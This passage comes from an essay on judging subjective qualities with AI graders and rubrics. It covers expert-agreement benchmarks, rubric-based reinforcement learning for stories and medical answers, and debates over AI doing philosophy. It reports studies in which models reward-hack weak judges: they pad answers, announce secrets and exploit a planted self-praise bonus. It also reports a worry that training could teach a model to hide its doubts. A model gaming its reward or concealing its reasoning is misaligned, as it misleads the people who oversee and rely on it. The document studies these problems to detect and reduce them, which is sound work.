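Viewers who grew up with the same television programmes can recognise a parody without being able to state a rule for it, much as Frank Sibley thought people see that a vase is delicate. Models can also pass on a rule that no person would accept. If the first model labels the longer jokes "surprising", the second can work out the rule, and the first will apply it consistently to new jokes. The test would count this as success because it uses no human labels.

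These findings are tentative because the figures for the rising group are forecasts, and about one criterion in eight could easily have been placed in a different group. The human studies also measured whether people gave the same labels, not whether one person could teach a criterion to another. Still, a developer can't assume that a criterion will work in a rubric just because experts agree about it, or that experts would accept it just because her models apply it consistently. She has to test both, and she may need to keep a human judge for some criteria.

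### Checking the steps instead of the answer

Goldfarb's experts had to settle on one label for each answer. In their paper, Andre Ye (who also wrote the essay on norms) and colleagues try to avoid this by checking how a model reaches an answer.

Their system answers a question with a branching set of decisions, which they call a conceptual multiverse. In the house example, the first decision might be whether a promise can bind someone after the person she promised has died. If she says yes, the next might be whether the promise's wording or its purpose matters more. Each choice leads to further decisions and eventually to an answer, and she can go back, choose differently and see what changes. This is meant to fix the problem of piling up answers, because she can find the decision where two answers diverge.

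A model builds the structure, a second process checks it and a third repairs what fails. The checker applies six tests:

- **Unambiguity:** two reasonable people who took the same step would arrive at roughly the same place.
- **Faithfulness:** a step does what its description tells the user, and nothing more.
- **Distinctness:** different options lead to different steps.
- **Consistency:** no option contradicts a choice the user has already made.
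- **Completeness:** no plausible option is missing.
- **Continuity:** each question follows naturally from the ones before.

None of these tests requires knowing whether she should sell. They would catch a step such as "so the promise lapses" if nothing before it explained why.

The checks still depend on somebody's view of good reasoning. Ye and colleagues worked with one philosophy professor, one AI alignment researcher and one poet, and the checks matched the experts' verdicts on 91% of held-out written test cases. A different professor might have set different checks. The philosopher remarked that colleagues would argue more about which questions are worth asking and which inferences are legitimate than about which path to take through a multiverse. The approach therefore moves some of the dispute from answers to methods, and on methods Chalmers found that philosophers can often recognise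 a good argument for a view they reject.

Fifteen students tried the system, five each in philosophy, alignment and poetry. The philosophy students wrote a short essay with help from ChatGPT, then explored a multiverse on the same question and revised the essay. One reversed their answer about whether being identical differs from being indistinguishable. Another still held that death is to be feared but distinguished several meanings of the question. Two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one only added open questions. The alignment students wrote instructions for how an assistant should handle a difficult request, and two of the five changed their ideal answer. Four of the five poetry students said they had learned something from the multiverse, and none said they had learned anything from ChatGPT.

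Everyone used the multiverse second, so some of the revisions may have come from having more time to think. Nobody judged whether the revised essays were better, and the study did not test the effect of the six checks separately from the rest of the system. It shows that people can use such a structure to revise their views, but not that they revise them well. Some participants also found the structure overwhelming. One philosophy student worried about handing over the inquiry to it but judged it very helpful in the end.

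Passing all six tests does not make an answer good, either. Kelly and McGrath's random killer could pass them all, because none of them assesses his starting conviction.

### What selection leaves out

An obvious objection to benchmarks like TASTE is that they leave out the problem they were meant to solve. People call research taste subjective because experts disagree about it, but TASTE is limited to comparisons on which experts mostly agree, and these cover only 50 of the 135 proposals. TasteBench's pairs of designs were even easier to judge, since its experts were unanimous on nearly all of them.

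A developer may use a judge model on every case, including those where experts disagree, after testing it only on cases where they agree. Suppose editors agree about 40 out of 100 pairs of openings. A judge that gets those 40 right, and picks the longer opening in the other 60, has a perfect score on a benchmark made from the 40. The developer could not tell from that score that the judge decides the other pairs by length alone.

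Baig and colleagues selected comparisons by one researcher's confidence and the gap between her scores, and then measured whether others agreed. This did not simply remove the disagreements, so the 77% could have come out lower. But they chose these filters partly because they raised agreement in the same data, which may make the estimate slightly too high. Goldfarb and colleagues keep the disputed cases but give each a single label, so a five-to-four split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. They admit that this hides ambiguity that may matter, and plan to record it in future.

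Defenders of selection can reply that a judge must pass the clear cases before anyone should trust it with contested ones. Failing an eyesight test is a good reason to keep someone off the road, even though passing it doesn't show that she can drive. Most models failed TASTE, so the test is useful for now even without contested cases. This reply will be weaker once models start to pass.

Developers could also keep the contested cases and score a judge on how well it predicts the way experts split. For example, six of ten experts might prefer opening A. Each vote for A counts as 1 and each vote against as 0, and the judge's penalty is the average squared difference between its prediction and the votes. A judge that gives A a 60% chance gets a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while one that gives A a 100% chance gets 0.4. Sorensen and colleagues propose a similar benchmark, which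 models different people's ratings separately. Such a test rewards a judge for predicting disagreement, but it has the limitation Ye complained of, because a judge could predict the split exactly without identifying any of the reasons behind it.

Even when a verdict is contested, those reasons can sometimes be graded directly. Careful arguments for opposite conclusions scored nearly equally on *MoReBench*'s rubrics, and the six checks above work on any path through a multiverse.

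When a dispute is about what will happen, developers can wait for the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments, so nobody had to agree about which experiments looked promising. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time. The problems came ready-made, so the test covers a different skill from TASTE, but it shows that models can fail to predict experts' preferences in one task and still beat experts in another. A similar approach could settle many of the disputes TASTE's researchers had about whether a technique would work.

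Experts can write criteria for each quality, test whether judges apply them alike and correct the misreadings, and still disagree about how much weight each quality should get. For example, two researchers might both give one proposal 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and another 3 and 5. If the first researcher puts 70% of the weight on importance, she prefers the first proposal, by 4.1 to 3.6. If the second puts 70% on tractability, he prefers the other, by 4.4 to 2.9. A benchmark's makers could publish both rankings with their weights, so that readers can see which priorities produce each ranking.

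## Training AI on a standard, and who may revise it

The makers of a benchmark can publish two rankings and let readers choose, but a developer who trains a model on a rubric has to settle on one set of weights for its criteria, and training then shapes the model to fit them. This is a harder test of premise (P4), that a standard can support a grade even if it can be revised and the external world doesn't determine it. Experts may grade well with such a standard, but in training a model produces many thousands of answers and repeats whatever scores highly, so any gap between the standard and good work will grow.

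### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning for the ferry story would go through these steps:

1. The model writes several openings in reply to the same request.
2. A judge model reads each opening and decides which criteria it meets.
3. A program turns those verdicts into a single number, the reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the group's average. Training makes openings like the better ones more likely and openings like the worse ones less likely.
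5. The altered model writes new openings, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

The reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that an opening earns:

R = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

The formula ignores the minus signs on bad features. Here is how it works with three criteria and four openings:

| Opening | Puts readers on the boat (+5) | Withholds something they want to know (+3) | Spells out the narrator's feelings (−2) | Reward |
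|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8 |
| C | No | No | No | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | 3/10 = 0.3 |

The average is 0.5, so training favours A and B. A common method, GRPO, also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.25. That gives B roughly +1.2 and A +0.8.

Now suppose A contains the sentence "I had a secret", and a careless judge counts this as withholding something. A's reward rises to 1.0, the highest in the group, and the next batch of openings will contain more narrators who announce secrets. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score, intentionally or not, without improving what the score was meant to measure.

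### A judge that gives too much credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge supplying the rewards. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers but did not influence the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, the whole panel rejected.

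| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In the panel's opinion, most of what the model had newly "learned" under the weak judge by the end was not there. These figures are probably too low, because any one panel member's dissent kept a credit off the list.

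The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They marked a two-part criterion as met when an answer met only one part, they treated something as stated when it was at most implied, and they accepted material on the right topic that didn't make the required point. On the question of the house, for example, an answer might mention the woman's finances in one paragraph and her promise in another, and get credit for explaining how they bear on each other without doing so. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

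Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with different models. When they trained on medical rubrics, a stronger judge's score for the model peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. They argue that harshness alone can't explain this, because a judge that was always too harsh would give lower scores throughout, but its scores wouldn't fall as the training judge's rose. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors changed along with the model could produce the same curves.

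Developers keep using weak judges because they are cheap. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, too much for grading every answer at every step. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model would have been to write them without it. When that likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning the rubric. The measure's correlations with the panel's scores were between 0.91 and 0.97, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

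### A rubric that leaves too much out

Some of the problem remained even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with a version trained on medical questions under the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 86% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but about a point lower for relevance, nearly a point lower for factual accuracy and almost three points lower for conciseness.

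This probably happened because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list facts that a good answer should mention, and much harder to list every way it could ramble or mislead. The model therefore gained by adding material. The small rubric for the house has the same weakness, since eight of its ten points are for things to include. An answer could mention the promise, its purpose and the woman's finances, bury them among twenty irrelevant considerations, and still score 100.

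The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because nobody reran the training with more weight on omissions. The panel also consisted of models, and Mahmoud and colleagues had compared its verdicts with those of human experts on single criteria, not on choosing the better of two whole answers. Some patients might want the longer answer, but few would want to give up accuracy for it.

These tasks were in medicine and science, not ethics or literature. Medicine and science have facts that make an answer right or wrong, and the models still learned to exploit the rubrics. So a model exploiting a rubric for stories is no evidence that stories lack standards. But such exploitation does weaken any use of (P4) that goes straight from grading to training. A rubric may separate good answers from bad among those people had in mind when they wrote it, and then fail on answers a model produces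 to satisfy it.

### Training on stories

There is less evidence about fiction, but some of it is more direct. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve by GPT-5.2's assessment. The small model began to repeat phrases, and some stories contained stray non-English words.

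In another experiment, they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality improved for only about the first 100 and then declined. A critic would probably expect this, because a plot can become so tidy that nothing in it is surprising. So a sound criterion can still be a bad thing to maximise.

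*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder fault called over-explanation, in which a model adds a long account of how well its story meets the user's request, even when it doesn't. A judge that scores each story separately may score such a story too highly. The paper's alternative is a judge that compares two pieces of writing. The judge states principles suited to that pair, writes a critique, and then gives each piece a mark out of ten. During training, the program picks one of the model's stories at random as a reference. The other stories earn +1 if they beat it and −1 if they don't, so the target rises as the model improves.

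Jia and colleagues report steady improvement and less reward hacking than with separate scores, though the curves they show as evidence come from another reward model. They call their rewards "verifiable", but they could verify only whether the judge picked the piece that people had preferred in the company's own data. Agreement with those preferences may be a useful target, but it doesn't make a story's quality checkable in the way the answer to a sum is.

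Judges can also have preferences that nobody knows about. To study them, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known ones, such as a half-point bonus for answers containing self-praise. In six of eight trials, the model learned to exploit the bonus, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. This is a problem for fiction, where the faults of a style are often close to its strengths. If restrained openings tend to have short sentences, a judge that favors short sentences will at first seem to be rewarding restraint.

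Wang and colleagues trained models on medical questions and following instructions, but they also tested the models' writing. On one writing benchmark, the original model scored 4.5. It scored 4.1 after medical training with the ordinary judge, and 3.3 after the same training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

### Changing the rubric during training

If a fixed rubric is easy to exploit, a developer can keep changing it. The simplest method is Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout. At each step, a program randomly removes some of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, and scores every answer to the same question on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer raises the score every time.

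When one criterion is removed, a similar one can keep rewarding the same trick. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, all three will be removed together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which raises the chance to one in two.

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57% with half the criteria dropped, compared with 50% without dropout. The score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it.

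Motwani and colleagues introduced their criteria one by one, adding another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest, so with four criteria in play the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, and it compares stories in pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's story to the original model's:

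| Method | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria dropped at random, separate scores | 65.7% |
| Criteria added gradually, separate scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% |

Most of the gain here came from comparing pairs. Adding criteria gradually did not improve this score on its own, but when combined with pairs it let the model keep improving for more than 1,000 steps and kept its stories more varied. The order of the criteria also mattered, as Rawls suspected it might in reflective equilibrium. On another writing benchmark, three random orders gave win rates of 51%, 62% and 72%.

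Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original, a small untrained model, 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, which works out to a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.53, or moderate agreement. But the annotators compared the stories only with the original model's, so their preferences don't show how the method compares with a fixed rubric or a competent author.

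These methods fit (P4) well in one respect, since the standards that changed during training did better than the fixed ones. Yet neither method revises a standard in the sense of (P2). Dropout removes criteria at random and the curriculum adds them on a schedule, but both use a list of criteria completed before training begins. If that list omits something important, such as whether a story is enjoyable to read, neither method will add it.

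### When the model helps to write the rubric

Other methods change the criteria themselves, partly because a criterion can stop helping the model improve even though it still matters. Once every opening puts readers on the boat, each one gets the same five points, which cancel out when the program subtracts the average.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) therefore proposes training two models together, one that answers questions and one that writes criteria for judging the answers. In the similarly named *EvoRubric* (2026), training improves both the answers and the criteria. It rewards criteria that pass a check and help tell the answers apart. The program keeps some criteria for later and can retire any that no longer distinguish between answers.

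In mathematics the results can be sensible. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) shows how a rubric for a problem about the area of a rectangle changed during training. The later version named the substitution and the quadratic equation that a solution should contain, which made partial credit easier to award. Across 100 problems, the share of criteria that were bare labels fell from 21% to 10%. According to the paper, such figures describe the form of the criteria and do not directly measure how well they separate good answers from bad.

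For stories, the danger is that a criterion can separate answers by something that doesn't matter. If half of the openings mention a gull, "mentions a gull" divides them perfectly. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) guards against this by rewarding a model for criteria that are met more often when the final answer is correct. The ferry story and the house have no correct final answer, so this check can't be applied to them.

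The model may also come to favour criteria that its own answers already meet. It could redefine "good opening" to protect its habits, as Delta redefined "polyhedron", even if no one intended it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) warns that changing the rubric and model together risks feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator. Chen and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect AI agents to generate their own rubrics as standards, which would drive the agents' growth instead of constraining it from outside.

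*EvoRubric* reduces the danger by keeping three things fixed throughout: a base rubric, the model that checks new criteria and the model that grades the answers. This resembles Sellars's picture of inquiry, except that his inquirers can later question what they now hold fixed. In *EvoRubric*, the model being trained can never revise the base rubric, so the people who write it have the final say over the standard. Whether they should have it depends on how well they could judge the cases that AI systems will face.

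### Extending concepts as people would

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will sometimes have to do this revising themselves. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. He points out that much of philosophy consists of taking a concept that people apply confidently to familiar cases and working out how it applies to strange ones. Advanced AI systems will meet many strange cases, some too complicated for people to follow.

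His main example is manipulation. Most people can tell brainwashing from honest advice, but they have no clear view of emotional rhetoric. A system that could predict exactly how someone would react to each possible wording would face this problem constantly. It couldn't always ask the person where the line is, because she might not have time to answer or might not understand the situation. Her answer might also reverse depending on how the system worded the question, in which case asking would itself be a kind of manipulation.

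Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend such a concept. When someone is deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are wrong, for example, different ways of refining the same moral outlook might give different verdicts, and perhaps none of them is the true one. People may still want the concept extended in their own way because it is theirs, even if they can't say exactly what that way is. So he wants AI systems that do philosophy in ways people would endorse on reflection. He expects that capable systems will eventually be able to do this, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to.

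This is (P4) applied to revision itself. How well a system extends "manipulation" would depend only on what people would accept after reflection. Like reflective equilibrium, this view faces the problem that different people may accept different things. Carlsmith acknowledges this and leaves open whose reflection should count.

He also limits the claim, since people constantly make philosophical mistakes and survive most of them. A concept has to withstand only the pressure a system actually puts on it, and he thinks a system that regulates its conduct by honesty will meet fewer odd cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Motwani and colleagues' stories, which got worse when a model pursued one good criterion too far, are a small example of that pressure.

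### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years about what philosophy is, agrees with much of this. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he describes philosophy as a way of handling unfamiliar cases. People can sometimes notice that a case is new and feel confused by it, while a machine would confidently apply what it had learned. But in a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* he says that Carlsmith understates the difficulties.

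One doubt is that feedback from human philosophers is slow and expensive, and there is no trustworthy ground truth to check it against. Another is that human evaluations do not seem safe when a far more capable system is optimising against them. The medical experiments give the second some support, since even a small model was able to mislead the judge. Dai also suspects that a system might look competent at philosophy while lacking important parts of it, and that nobody would find out until it had overtaken people at nearly everything else.

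Dai's last doubt concerns the word "human-like". Philosophers disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be mistaken. Developers would then have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, errors included, or find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable. Elsewhere he suggests that the solution would be an account of how to reflect on values that convinces everyone. The history of philosophy offers little hope of finding one. A grader could work with less, such as agreement that certain answers are bad.

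Training may also interfere with the reasoning that Carlsmith hopes for. Dai argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that a competent philosopher should currently be uncertain about the nature of values. A system with that uncertainty can't be sure that serving human wishes is right, because an objective morality might exist and conflict with them. Training that rewards loyalty to people could therefore teach it to suppress or hide that doubt. A reader replied that one system could do philosophical research while others followed instructions, so no single system would need to be both philosophically competent and loyal. Dai's worry would then apply mainly to the people who read the research and decide what to do with it.

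### A ladder of graders

If people can't judge the hardest cases, perhaps they can train AI systems that can. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes what it calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce somewhat better AI philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. At every stage, the graders should reward skill in argument rather than agreement with their own conclusions.

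The plan depends on graders being able to recognise work that is better than their own. People often can, since many readers can see that a great philosopher's books are good even though they could never have written them. Motwani and colleagues found something similar with stories. Their model could pick out better stories than it typically wrote, and its writing improved when it was trained on the choices of a frozen copy of the original model. But this was only one small step, which people could check by reading the stories, and nobody could check the higher steps.

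Small errors may also compound. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on a sound sense of good philosophy, the chance of it surviving ten generations would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). In a Forethought interview with the essay's author, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. They also discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in mediocre views. If the process had started in Britain in 1780, the first generation might have marked down some of the arguments against slavery, and later generations might never have recovered them.

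Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning might improve without converging, so that the ideal Kantian would be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian. The essay suggests building several ladders as a check and trusting the conclusions they share. This check helps only if the ladders are independent, but they may all start from the same books and the same few philosophy departments.

### Choosing a method by its record

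The essay's preferred plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many systems that reason in different ways, for instance some that put more weight on intuitions and others that put more on simple theories. They would then test all the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the moral questions to those that did best.

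This avoids the ladder's main difficulty, because nobody has to recognise good philosophy by reading it. The weak step is the inference from success on checkable questions to success on philosophical ones. A preference for simple theories may work well in physics because physical truths support one another. If Queloz is right that truths about value support one another much less, the same preference would mislead in ethics. Two systems could also do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about the house, because one starts with a stronger sense of what people owe the dead. The essay admits that success may depend on having the right starting intuitions, which no forecasting contest can test.

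*MoReBench* provides weak evidence against this step of the plan. It found no clear link between models' moral reasoning and their mathematics, but its rubrics may have been too narrow, and the models differed in many ways besides their methods of reasoning. A fairer trial would train one model to reason in several different ways and test whether the versions that forecast best also give the moral arguments that philosophers on both sides of a question find strongest.

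Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and that such systems would likely at least come closer than people do. Dai is less confident. In the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether the wisdom of leading systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people will have to keep revising the standards themselves for some time.

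### Graders who have learned from the model

Human judgement is a useful check on a model only while it is partly independent of the model, but there is evidence that AI changes how people write and what they think. In a 2024 study in *Science Advances*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative on average, but those stories also resembled one another more.

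Opinions can shift too. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI writing assistant that favoured one side leaned towards that side, both in their texts and in a survey afterwards. ChatGPT's moral advice had a similar influence in the experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, though most readers believed it had not affected them. All three experiments tested short encounters with models that are now old, so they can't show how large or lasting the effect is among people who use AI every day.

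Suppose a judge model and a group of editors agree on which opening is better in 60 of 100 pairs. The editors then spend a year revising stories with a model that has the same tastes as the judge. When they mark the same pairs again, they agree with the judge on 75. The judge has not changed, so either the editors have learned to see something they had missed or they have got used to AI prose. The higher figure would look like progress either way. If the developer trained the next model on the editors' new verdicts, that model would pick up the change in their judgments and might push it further.

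Influence alone doesn't invalidate a judgement. Alice Walker and June Jordan changed how people read Zora Neale Hurston by giving reasons that others could test on other books. A developer can ask the editors for such reasons too. If an editor now prefers a plainer opening but can't say what was wrong with her earlier verdict, or can't apply that reason to a story written without AI, her taste has probably drifted.

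The developer can also record editors' verdicts and reasons before those editors start working with the model, and ask some editors who don't use AI to mark the same pairs. Such editors will become harder to find, which is a good reason to collect their judgements now. The recorded verdicts should not bind anyone forever, because critics in 1950 also had settled views about Hurston. But with a dated record, later editors could at least see how far their standard had moved, and would have to explain why.
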